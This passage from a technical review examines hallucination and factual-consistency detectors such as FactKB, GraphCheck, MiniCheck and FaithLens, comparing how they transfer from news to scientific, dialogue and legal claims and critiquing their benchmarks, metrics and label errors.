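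$$d_i = \underset{e_j \in \mathcal{E}_{e_i}}{\text{concat}}\left[\epsilon(e_i)\;\varphi(r_k \mid a_{ij}=k)\;\epsilon(e_j)\;\text{separator}\right]$$

A program then hides entities and relations at random, each with a probability of 15%. One resulting text contains "Johannes Kepler is an ____" and "Johannes Kepler is the author of Astronomia nova", so the model can use the book to guess "astronomer". The paper's version of this example also gives Kepler's birthplace as Italy, though he was born in what is now Germany. The model would learn this error as readily as a true fact.

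"Evidence extraction" takes one random triple, hides its last entity and adds the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article about the entity that comes first:

$$d_i = \epsilon(e_i)\;\varphi(r_k)\;\text{____}\;\text{Wikipedia}(e_i)$$

For example, "Hillary Clinton party affiliation ____" comes before a paragraph that describes her as a member of the Democratic Party. The answer is in the paragraph, so this task is the closest of the three to checking a claim against a document.

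"Knowledge walk" follows a chain of links. It starts at a random entity $e_{(0)}$, moves to a random neighbour, and repeats this for $K=5$ steps:

$$d_i = \epsilon(e_{(0)})\;\underset{i=0,\dots,K-1}{\text{concat}}\left[\varphi(r_{(i,i+1)})\;\epsilon(e_{(i+1)})\right]$$

A made-up example of a five-step walk is "Ada Lovelace child of Lord Byron died in Missolonghi located in ____ has neighbour Albania has capital Tirana". To fill in "Greece", the model has to combine the fact before the blank with the fact after it. If every entity had ten links, each starting point would have 100,000 such walks, so the researchers used a random sample of 100,000 walks in total.

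Feng and colleagues trained a separate model on each task. The training texts ranged from 2.7 to 12.2 million tokens, which is small for a language model, and the models went through them five times. Training for much longer made the detector worse, possibly because the model began to forget what it had learned earlier. Combining the three tasks did not improve the detector either.

### Learning to judge summaries

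Each of the three models then learned to label news summaries from FactCollect as "factual" or "non-factual". The input is a summary, a separator and the article. FactCollect supplied 8,667 pairs for training, 300 for validation and 600 for testing.

Once trained, the detector does not use YAGO. Its knowledge of entities is stored in the model's weights, so it cannot look up an unfamiliar drug or protein. It is simple to run because it needs no question generation or parsing, but it gives one result for a whole summary and does not show where the error is.

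In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that Oxford City Council had looked for a new burial site and found nowhere suitable, but the summary says the council has approved one. FactCC scored this summary 1.00 and FactKB scored it 0.006. The council's decision could not have come from YAGO, so if the extra training helped here, it did so by changing how the model compares the two texts. The researchers selected their examples to show FactKB doing better than other detectors, so the examples don't indicate how often it does.

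On FRANK, a broader news benchmark, the best versions of FactKB had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human judgements, compared with 0.41 for RoBERTa without the fact training. The improvement was largest on semantic frame errors, which concern entities and the relations between them, as Feng and colleagues had predicted.

### From news to scientific claims

To measure transfer, the researchers tested the news-trained detectors, without further training, on 317 claims from CovidFact, 599 from HealthVer and 209 from SciFact. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. "RoBERTa" is the same model trained on FactCollect but without the fact training, and FactGraph is an earlier detector that converts the summary and article into graphs of their meaning.

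| Detector | News, pooled | CNN/DM only | XSum only | CovidFact | HealthVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | – | – | 52.7 | 46.8 | 49.0 |
| FactCC | 76.0 | 69.0 | 55.9 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| SummaC | 86.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| FactGraph | 86.3 | 73.0 | 68.6 | 57.6 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa | 76.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| FactKB, entity facts | 89.3 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
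| FactKB, evidence | 89.4 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 63.9 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| FactKB, walks | 89.1 | 78.3 | 76.4 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the older detectors did little better than chance on scientific claims. FactKB did better than plain RoBERTa on all three sets, and the version trained on entity facts did better by about 5 points.

That gain is probably real, because all three versions of FactKB beat RoBERTa on all three test sets by 3 to 6 points, which would be unlikely by chance. The 95% margin of error on a single score is about 7 points for SciFact, which has 209 claims, and about 4 for HealthVer. The paper's significance tests compare repeated training runs and don't account for the small size of the test sets.

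FactKB's news score of 89% is inflated, so it is harder to say how much accuracy it lost in the move from news. The same detector scored only 77% on CNN/DM summaries and 77% on XSum summaries when the two were scored separately. A pooled score can exceed both only if the collections have different error rates, because a detector can then raise its score by telling them apart. A program that called every CNN/DM summary factual and every XSum summary non-factual would score 50% on each collection. It would score 78% on a pool with equal numbers from each, given FRANK's error rates of 43% for CNN/DM and 92% for XSum.

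The next table, calculated from the scores above, shows how the transfer gap depends on this choice.

| Detector | Mean of the three science sets | Gap from pooled news score | Gap from mean of CNN/DM and XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 56.6 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa | 57.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| FactKB, entity facts | 62.6 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

By either measure, FactKB has a larger transfer gap than RoBERTa. Training on facts added about 15 points within each news collection but only 5 on scientific claims. FactKB is therefore the better detector in both settings, but most of its gain on news did not carry over to science. RoBERTa's gap is small partly because it performed poorly on news to begin with.

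### Whether the facts mattered

YAGO is a general knowledge base, so training on it does not directly test whether a lack of biomedical knowledge causes a detector to fail on biomedical claims. Feng and colleagues also tried a biomedical knowledge base, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), but tested the resulting detector only on news.

With RoBERTa and the knowledge-walk task, training on UMLS gave 88.4% on the pooled news test, almost the same as YAGO's 89.1%. ConceptNet and Atomic, which contain everyday common sense, each gave 87.4%. The medical terminology in UMLS can hardly have added much knowledge of the people and places in BBC reports. The benefit on news therefore seems to come much more from training the model to predict entities and relations, or simply from additional training, than from knowledge of the particular entities.

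The experiment has no control that would separate these possibilities, such as RoBERTa given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. The RoBERTa baseline may also be weak. A version of FactCC trained with human labels reached 83.9% on the pooled news test, nearly 8 points above RoBERTa, even though FactCC is built on the older BERT.

If missing knowledge is the main obstacle, training on UMLS should help with SciFact more than training on YAGO does, and more than it helps with news. Feng and colleagues could have made these comparisons with what they had, but did not report them.

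### Summaries and claims

The news-to-science test also changed the task from judging summaries of whole articles to judging single claims. Many of the false claims were made deliberately, unlike a summariser's errors.

For SciFact, an expert wrote negations of existing claims (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Fact or Fiction*). For CovidFact, a program replaced important words in the true claims with their opposites (*COVID-Fact*, 2021).

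The test also left out the "not enough information" cases, which make up about 37% of the original SciFact and 41% of HealthVer.

Refuted scientific claims often require more than recognising entities. Wadden and colleagues examined the mistakes of their own system on SciFact and identified five abilities that it lacked:

| Ability | Claim | Evidence in the abstract | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
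| Background knowledge | Rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies | Rapamycin extends the life of adult *Drosophila* | Supported |
| Direction of change | Inhibiting an enzyme impairs fat production | Suppressing it increased fat production | Refuted |
| Numbers | Bariatric surgery improves resolution of diabetes | The hazard ratio for resolution is 9.29 | Supported |
| Cause and effect | A protein reduces tumour aggression | Removing the protein inhibits tumour progression | Refuted |
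| Reference to earlier text | Low-fat diets harm infants' development | The "intervention group" developed as well as the control group | Refuted |

A biomedical knowledge base would help with the fruit fly example, since it could link *Drosophila* to fruit flies. It would help much less with the protein example, where a detector has to infer that if removing a protein slows a tumour, the protein probably makes the tumour worse. This inference involves a relation in a broad sense, but predicting missing entities doesn't obviously teach a model to make it.

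Some results suggest that detectors transfer better to science when their training data already consists of short claims. Wadden and colleagues trained the larger version of RoBERTa on different sets of claims and tested it on SciFact's development set, giving it the relevant sentences from each abstract. Its accuracy in choosing among three labels was 67.6% after training on FEVER's Wikipedia claims, 71.3% after training on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, and 75.7% after training on SciFact itself. Training on another genre therefore lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points. The effect of genre alone is probably larger, because FEVER has far more training claims than SciFact's 809.

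In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026), a general entailment model also did reasonably well without any scientific training. The model, trained on FEVER and two general sets of entailment pairs, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on 166 supported or refuted SciFact claims, although the researchers chose its threshold using the same claims.

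Their headline result, which is much worse for the entailment model, is misleading. On a larger mixture of SciFact and clinical-trial claims, the model's macro-F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, a small general-purpose language model. Half of those claims had the label "not enough evidence", but the rule for combining sentence scores ignored the entailment model's "neutral" scores and compared support only with contradiction. It could return "not enough evidence" only when support made up between 48% and 52% of the total, so the system could almost never give the most common correct answer. Every "not enough evidence" claim also came from the clinical-trial set, and every contradicted claim came from SciFact, so the effects of label and dataset cannot be separated.

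Each of these experiments differs from FactKB's in model, input or metric, so they can't show exactly how much of FactKB's loss came from the change of task. Testing FactKB on machine-written summaries of scientific papers would measure this more directly. *FactPICO* (2024) ran such a test with older detectors, on plain-language summaries of medical evidence. One detector, Dependency-Arc Entailment (DAE), concentrates on relations by checking each grammatical link between words separately. Its rank correlation with human judgements was only 0.12 to 0.13, depending on which aspect of a trial the annotators had assessed, so checking relations one at a time evidently doesn't guarantee good results on medical summaries. QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions, reached 0.18 to 0.24.

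### Pretraining on text from the target field

A developer who wants a detector for biomedical papers can also start from a language model that has read many of them. Chundru and Biswas reported that this was the most effective way to adapt a detector to SciFact. They compared PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical abstracts and papers, with DeBERTa-v3, a general-purpose model:

| Model | Trained on HaluEval | Trained on 484 SciFact pairs | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
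|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Yes | No | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | No | Yes | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Yes | Yes | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | No | Yes | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT learned the task only from SciFact pairs, and the researchers did not test it without them, so its AUROC of 0.808 does not measure transfer from HaluEval. The only detector in the table that had no SciFact labels performed barely better than chance.

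The test set has only 106 claims, but the difference between PubMedBERT and DeBERTa is large enough to be convincing. The 95% margin of error is about 0.09 for PubMedBERT's AUROC and 0.12 for DeBERTa's. The small improvement from training DeBERTa on HaluEval before SciFact, however, could easily be due to chance. PubMedBERT was also the only model more accurate than accepting every claim, which would score 0.65.

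Chundru and Biswas attribute the HaluEval detector's failure to the technical vocabulary, cautious language and citation-based reasoning of scientific claims, but their results suggest another cause. When they removed the source text from HaluEval's question-answering examples, the detector's F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so it could evidently recognise most of ChatGPT's false answers without checking them against anything. That would not help on SciFact, where a model that sees only the claim does badly. The detector did use the source for summaries, where removing it lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.73.

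The researchers conclude that the pretraining text matters more for transfer than the labelled examples do. Other experiments on SciFact, by Wadden and colleagues, support part of this conclusion. RoBERTa-base reached 62.9% accuracy, while BioMedRoBERTa, a model of the same size further trained on scientific papers, reached 71.7%. The comparison is fairly clean because both models were trained on the same SciFact labels.

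However, the larger general-purpose RoBERTa reached 75.7% without the scientific papers, and training it on FEVER before SciFact raised this to 81.9%. Wadden and colleagues examined 44 cases that the FEVER training had corrected. In 36 of them, the model trained only on SciFact had wrongly found no evidence. FEVER seems to have taught the model to recognise general phrases such as "is associated with". So a larger model or more labelled claims from another genre can help as much as biomedical text.

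Missing biomedical knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the only reason DeBERTa did poorly in Chundru and Biswas's study. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) trained a larger general-purpose DeBERTa on about twice as many SciFact pairs and reached a macro-F1 of 0.88. On HealthVer, the model's score fell to 0.44, and adding more SciFact training data raised it only to 0.48.

Both datasets check health or biomedical claims against research, so this is a change of dataset, not of document genre. It shows that a detector that performs well on one set of claims may fail on another from the same field.

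Biomedical pretraining did not prevent this failure. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) compared BioLinkBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical papers, with three general-purpose language models. Each model was trained on 1,008 examples from one of two datasets and tested on both. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

| Model | SciFact → SciFact | SciFact → HealthVer | HealthVer → HealthVer | HealthVer → SciFact |
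|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

Mistral-7B transferred better than BioLinkBERT in both directions between HealthVer and SciFact. Even when BioLinkBERT had ten times as many HealthVer examples, it scored only 60.8 on SciFact. The general-purpose models are far larger, though, so the comparison does not show that biomedical pretraining is useless. Size alone did not ensure better transfer, since Qwen did worse than BioLinkBERT when moving from HealthVer to SciFact.

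Kumar blames the sharp drop in performance from SciFact to HealthVer on a shortcut. In the SciFact training data, every "not enough information" example had an empty evidence field. The models learned to rely on the empty field and identified these cases perfectly on SciFact. In HealthVer, such cases come with relevant but inconclusive text, and BioLinkBERT's F1 on them was 0.3%.

The shortcut comes from how Kumar prepared the data and can be avoided. Wadden and colleagues had filled the same blank fields with the most similar sentences from the cited abstract. Košprdić and colleagues gave their model whole abstracts for every label, and its score still halved on HealthVer, so something besides the blank fields must make SciFact a poor preparation for HealthVer.

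All four models did worst on refuted claims when moved from HealthVer to SciFact. BioLinkBERT's F1 was 22% on refuted claims and 71% on supported ones. Even after training on SciFact itself, Mistral misjudged a claim that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, when the evidence stated the reverse. Both texts mention the same two groups and the same number, and only the direction of the relation differs, so identifying the entities is not enough to detect the contradiction.

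### Graphs built from the documents

Some newer detectors use graphs during the check itself. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract triples from both the claim and the document. A small neural network turns the two resulting graphs into vectors, which a large language model receives along with the original texts. The graph network learns from 14,000 artificial examples based on *MiniCheck*'s training data, while the large model stays unchanged. The related detector FactCG uses graphs only to create training examples.

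Because the graph comes from the document, GraphCheck does not need prior knowledge of its entities. This should be an advantage in a new genre. The table compares Llama 3.3 70B alone with the same model plus graphs, in balanced accuracy:

| Test set | Source documents | Without graphs | With graphs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (XSum) | News | 60.1 | 72.9 | +12.8 |
| AggreFact (CNN/DM) | News | 53.5 | 62.4 | +8.9 |
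| SummEval | News | 57.6 | 67.3 | +9.7 |
| ExpertQA | Mixed web documents | 54.3 | 60.3 | +6.0 |
| CovidFact | COVID-19 research and web pages | 69.0 | 71.5 | +2.5 |
| SciFact | Biomedical abstracts | 85.7 | 89.4 | +3.7 |
| PubHealth | Texts on public health | 76.9 | 73.6 | −3.3 |

The graphs helped most on news and hardly at all on medical claims, where the average gain was 1 point. Chen and colleagues emphasise that GraphCheck beats *MiniCheck* by 8 points on the medical sets, which they see as evidence that GraphCheck generalises well. But Llama without graphs already beats *MiniCheck* by 7 points there, so nearly all the advantage comes from the much larger language model.

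Chen and colleagues suggest that graphs are mainly useful for long texts. CovidFact and PubHealth have short documents, which Llama can handle without a graph. SciFact's documents are longer, but Llama was already right so often that there was little room for improvement. If this explanation is correct, the pattern reflects document length and difficulty more than genre.

The gains on news may also be overstated. The researchers tried two kinds of graph network, and the main results report the better one for each test set. On XSum, one added 12.8 points and the other 4.7. Training on 14,000 labelled examples could also have taught the system where to set the boundary between supported and unsupported claims, whatever the graphs contained. The paper reports no results for a system with the same training but no graph.

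These SciFact scores are not comparable with FactKB's, because Chen and colleagues counted claims without evidence as unsupported, while Feng and colleagues removed them.

### Looking facts up in a medical graph

Another approach is to check a claim against an existing knowledge graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) points out that older methods of this kind usually assume that a claim contains one fact and that its entities are in the graph. Free text written by a language model often meets neither condition.

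*MedRAGChecker* (2026) links claims in medical answers to two biomedical resources, the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG) and BioPortal, and measures the coverage of each. DRKG's coverage ranged from 45% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research papers, to 78% on LiveQA, a set of consumer health questions. BioPortal covered at least 93% on all four datasets tested.

Finding the entities was easier than finding the relations between them. The checker found 84% of single entities but only 51% of entity pairs in one medical language model's answers on LiveQA. Even when a claim could be linked to a graph, checking it against the graph gave the same result as an entailment model in only 36% to 54% of cases. This disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong, but it does mean a developer can't treat them as interchangeable.

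All of these tests are in medicine, which has unusually good knowledge graphs. General knowledge bases have no entries for the people in a Reddit thread or for what they said to one another, so a detector for social media would have to build its graph from the thread itself, as GraphCheck does from its documents. Chen and colleagues did not test GraphCheck on social media threads.

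## Broad training data and language models as judges

A developer can also train a detector on varied examples, without specialist knowledge, in the hope that it learns to compare any claim with any document. Another option is to use a large language model as the judge without special training. Both approaches clearly outperform detectors built for news, but their scores still vary considerably between datasets.

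### How MiniCheck makes its training examples

MiniCheck argues that older detectors fail to check every fact in a claim, so it introduces two procedures for generating many claims that each contain several facts.

The claim-to-document procedure starts from about 400 Wikipedia sentences. One says that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.

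1. GPT-3.5 splits the sentence into its two facts, the number of people and the capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, these say that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity.
3. GPT-4 writes a short document that includes all four sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the four sentences left out. A check removes those that still support the claim, which was 53% of them.
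5. A program pairs each document with the whole claim and with each fact on its own.

| Sentence left out | "Over 5,000 are staying there" | "It holds 3,000" | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | supported | supported | supported |
| The caravan has over 5,000 members | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| The stadium used to hold 1,500 | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| A renovation doubled its capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

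When the document leaves out the renovation, the label of the whole claim flips, even though the document still mentions the caravan, the stadium and the old capacity. The same claim appears with both labels, so a detector can't learn to predict the label from the claim alone.

The document-to-claim procedure uses about 300 real articles from Google News. A program cuts each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The program then deletes the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text no longer supports. The procedure also pairs each summary sentence with the other two parts of the article, which may support only some of it.

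Three of the developers checked 40 examples from each procedure and found that the automatic labels were right for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the others. A single human annotator was right for 85% and 88%, respectively.

MiniCheck's training set combines 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of entailment pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. On LLM-AggreFact, which covers news, meetings, interviews and web documents, the best of the original MiniCheck models averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, but only 59.9% when trained on the ANLI examples alone. GPT-4 scored 75.3% and cost over 400 times as much to run.

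MiniCheck scored 77% on council meetings and 74% on interviews, compared with 70% on CNN/DM and 74% on XSum. None of its synthetic training examples come from meetings or interviews, so the first two scores measure transfer to new genres. Removing the examples based on news articles lowered its score by about 7 points on CNN/DM and by just as much on two sets of web documents, ClaimVerify and LFQA, so training on real articles evidently helped with more than news.

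### Quantity and variety

AlignScore, a detector from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples covering seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrasing and summarisation. It averaged 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact, about 4 points below MiniCheck, which was trained on 35,000 examples.

MiniCheck's model is twice the size of AlignScore's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training data. *MiniCheck* includes a better comparison, in which AlignScore's model received further training on MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic examples. Its average rose to 72.7%, so a small amount of well-chosen data improved a model that had already trained on millions of examples.

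Two later detectors focus on claims that take several steps to check. FactCG uses 52,000 examples, including MiniCheck's, and creates its new claims by linking facts in a graph. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClearCheck. A language model makes ClearCheck's examples by taking a fact from one Wikipedia article, asking a question about it, answering the question from another article and repeating the process. The resulting claim depends on several articles, so removing one can make it unsupported.

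Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ANLI, with and without 25,000 of these multi-step examples. Adding the examples raised macro-F1 by 5 points on HoVer, whose claims combine up to four Wikipedia articles, and by 7.5 points on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. The gain was only 1 point on SciFact and 0.3 on LLM-AggreFact, so the examples mostly helped the model check multi-step claims.

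*Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* was an earlier attempt to train on broad data, and its "domains" include both genres and tasks. It pooled 11 human-labelled datasets for training and tested on 22, some of them held-out parts of the training sets. Its best average AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.767 for MiniCheck and 0.731 for AlignScore, though all of these models are now old.

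On four sets of dialogue and meeting summaries, however, that detector averaged 0.72 and MiniCheck 0.79, although both start from the same language model. The paper attributes the gap to the lack of dialogue in the detector's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because MiniCheck's synthetic examples contain no dialogue either, and a Llama model trained on the same 11 datasets as the detector averaged 0.78.

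### Training on Wikipedia before news

Data from another genre can help even when a detector trained on it alone does badly. The blog post *Out-of-Domain Finetuning to Bootstrap Hallucination Detection* describes an experiment with BART, which had already learned general entailment. The author trained it on Wikipedia summaries, on summaries of about 400 BBC articles, or on one and then the other. The test set had one consistent and one inconsistent summary for each of 100 other BBC articles.

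The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random classifier would score about 0.5 because half the summaries are inconsistent.

| Additional training | Area under the curve | Recall at a threshold of 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | – | – |
| Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| News | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
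| Wikipedia, then news | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The Wikipedia data made the same 400 news articles far more useful, though it would have seemed nearly worthless to a developer who tested only the Wikipedia-trained version. Wadden and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained on Wikipedia claims before scientific ones.

The experiment is small, and its author reports one result for each setup. The news-only model's precision of 0.67 is based on about three flagged summaries. Both datasets also contain consistent summaries that people made by correcting inconsistent ones, so the Wikipedia stage may have partly trained the model to recognise edited text. The method does not always work so well. Chundru and Biswas gained little on SciFact by training first on HaluEval's artificial errors.

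### FaithLens: filtering and rewards

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with FactCG's 52,000 examples and discards nearly half of them. Its detector, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gives a verdict and a written explanation.

They set aside 16,700 of the harder examples for later. For the other 35,600, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. Three filters then reduced these to 11,900:

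- **Label correctness.** The filter drops an example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the dataset's label. This removed 14,300 examples, or 40%.
- **Explanation quality.** The filter keeps an example only if reading the explanation makes the untrained Llama model more confident in the correct label. This removed 4,400.
- **Diversity.** A program sorts the examples into ten clusters by meaning and picks the most central example of each. It keeps a candidate only if showing it to Llama as a worked example raises Llama's confidence in the correct label for at least five of those ten. This removed 5,000.

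The filters measure confidence by perplexity, which is $1/p$ for a one-token label that the model assigns probability $p$. Lower perplexity means higher confidence.

The label filter removes mistakes, but it also removes hard examples that DeepSeek got wrong. Si and colleagues added the diversity filter partly to counter this bias towards easy cases. But the diversity filter favours examples that help with many kinds of text, so it would probably remove an example that helps only with one unusual genre.

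After training on the filtered examples, the detector went through reinforcement learning on the 16,700 harder ones. It generated seven answers for each claim. An answer earned one point for the correct verdict, one if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict, and one for following the required format. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for their claim more likely.

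These steps account for most of FaithLens's advantage. FaithLens had a mean macro-F1 of 86.4 across 12 datasets, compared with 79.1 for the same Llama model trained directly on all 52,000 labels. FactCG, a far smaller model, scored 78.2 with the same data.

### Scores across twelve datasets

The 12 datasets are HoVer and the 11 in a later version of LLM-AggreFact, which adds RAGTruth. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a detector's 12 scores, and "MiniCheck" is a later version of that model with 7 billion parameters.

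| Detector | Mean | Spread | CNN/DM | XSum | Interviews | Council meetings | ClaimVerify | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 5.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 88.6 | 93.3 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 7.5 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | 6.6 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
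| FactCG | 78.2 | 7.0 | 76.9 | 68.1 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 90.0 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 12.0 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 92.2 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied, since each mean has a margin of error of about 2 points. Checking all 12 datasets cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

A low spread suggests that a detector works about equally well on every dataset, but small samples produce some spread by chance. Eleven of the datasets have only 83 to 93 examples each. A detector that was right 86% of the time on every dataset would still show a spread of about 3.5. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a spread of roughly 3 for FaithLens, 5 for GPT-5.2, 6 for MiniCheck and 11 for AlignScore. The detectors rank in the same order as before, and FaithLens looks close to uniform across datasets.

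AlignScore's large spread comes mostly from the CNN/DM test set, which has 62 supported summaries and 21 unsupported ones. A program that accepted every summary would score 43 on it, and AlignScore scores only 45.7. Without CNN/DM, AlignScore's spread would be 7.7.

Five of these six detectors scored lowest on one of the two news datasets, which suggests that distance from news is not the main problem. The sixth, ClearCheck, scored lowest on interviews. GPT-5.2 did worst on XSum, 7 points below its next-lowest score.

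The news datasets differ from the others in ways unrelated to genre. In the original LLM-AggreFact test set, a CNN/DM "claim" is a whole summary, averaging 58 words, while claims in the other datasets average 11 to 29. Judging a longer text leaves more room for mistakes, but tests of this explanation disagree. In *MiniCheck*, splitting the summaries into single facts raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy on CNN/DM from 52% to 66% but lowered the MiniCheck model's from 70% to 66%. When Si and colleagues tried splitting, AlignScore's macro-F1 rose by less than 2 points.

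Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, so two scores are comparable only if the benchmarks have similar examples, labels, units of text and metrics. To show how much the metric alone can matter, they used a dataset in which several people marked the hallucinated words in the same answers, and compared each person's markings with everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.75 when a marking only had to fall inside a larger one.

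The diversity filter seems to have made FaithLens's scores more even across test sets. Without it, the mean fell from 86.4 to 85.0 and the spread rose from 4.6 to 6.4. The biggest loss was on interviews, from 85.1 to 76.4, or about eight of 87 examples, while the score on RAGTruth rose from 86.8 to 91.3. The rise in spread is only modest evidence for the filter, because changing which model tested the explanations during reinforcement learning also moved the spread, between 3.8 and 5.4.

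### Errors in the labels

Si and colleagues used versions of the datasets that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. Seo's team started with 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and had four language models judge each one. Where a model disagreed with the label, other language models checked its reasoning, which left 344 examples for human reviewers. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%).

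Seo and colleagues warn that these rates may not hold for the full benchmarks. Before the check, they used a language model to remove about 42% of the examples as too vague to verify, and they balanced the two labels.

The label errors were unevenly distributed across datasets. Cleaning cut the number of unsupported CNN/DM summaries from 47 to 21, while SciFact had one ambiguous example out of 90. Noisy news labels can make a good detector look worse on news than it is, which would hide part of any real drop in its performance on scientific claims.

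Cleaning also changed the ranking of the detectors. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Some of this shift comes from the cleaning method. An example could be corrected or removed only if one of the four language models had disagreed with its label, which favours detectors that tend to agree with those models. The ranking excludes the four models, but o1 may well tend to agree with them.

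The same selection explains why every detector did so badly on the ambiguous examples. These examples are in the set because language models had disagreed with their original labels, so low scores for language models are expected. Against those labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4, far below random guessing. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

### Prompts, and text from specialist fields

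A few worked examples in the prompt can improve a language model's judgements a lot. Seo and colleagues wrote a prompt with nine examples, which helped all but one of the language models they tried. Across the 12 datasets, the examples raised GPT-4o's mean score from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1's from 76.8 to 85.1.

The nine examples came from ANLI and the synthetic Wikipedia data, not from any of the test datasets, so they probably helped by showing the models how strict to be. With them, o1 gained 14 points on CNN/DM and 16 on interviews but lost 1 on XSum. The gains suggest that much of o1's apparent weakness on CNN/DM and interviews arose because the labelling rule was unclear without examples. GPT-5.2's scores in the table above come from a prompt without examples, so they may understate its ability.

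Language models do well at checking the scientific claims in SciFact. o1 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored a macro-F1 of 93 when given worked examples, and MiniCheck scored 90 without any. All three scored lower, from 81 to 85, on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact. The news-trained detectors that Feng and colleagues tested did far worse on SciFact, although that test used different claims and a different metric.

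The cleaned SciFact set has only 89 short claims. It has been public since 2020, so a language model may have been trained on the claims, or may be able to label them correctly without the abstract. High scores on SciFact therefore don't show that a model can check a summary of a whole paper.

ExpertQA, a dataset of expert questions, looked very hard in 2024, when GPT-4 and MiniCheck both had a balanced accuracy of 59%. On the 86 examples left after cleaning, GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of 83 and the later MiniCheck had 73. The models and the metric had also changed, but faulty or ambiguous labels probably caused part of the original difficulty.

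*When Citations Mislead* (2026) introduces a benchmark of individual legal claims based on recent appellate decisions and describes hallucination detection for legal answers based on retrieved documents as particularly underexplored. General scores are a poor substitute for a legal benchmark because a real legal citation may not support the claim attached to it.

Casual language alone does not seem to be a serious obstacle. In *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, even GPT-3.5 had a higher AUROC on summaries of everyday chats (0.83) than on AggreFact's summaries from XSum (0.78) or CNN/DM (0.67). However, linguists wrote those chats, so they are tidier than real social-media threads.

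### One threshold for every dataset

*MiniCheck* compared a fixed threshold, set at the midpoint of each detector's score range, with one tuned on labelled examples from each dataset. The table gives average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact.

| Detector | Fixed threshold | Tuned for each dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
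| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | 2.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |

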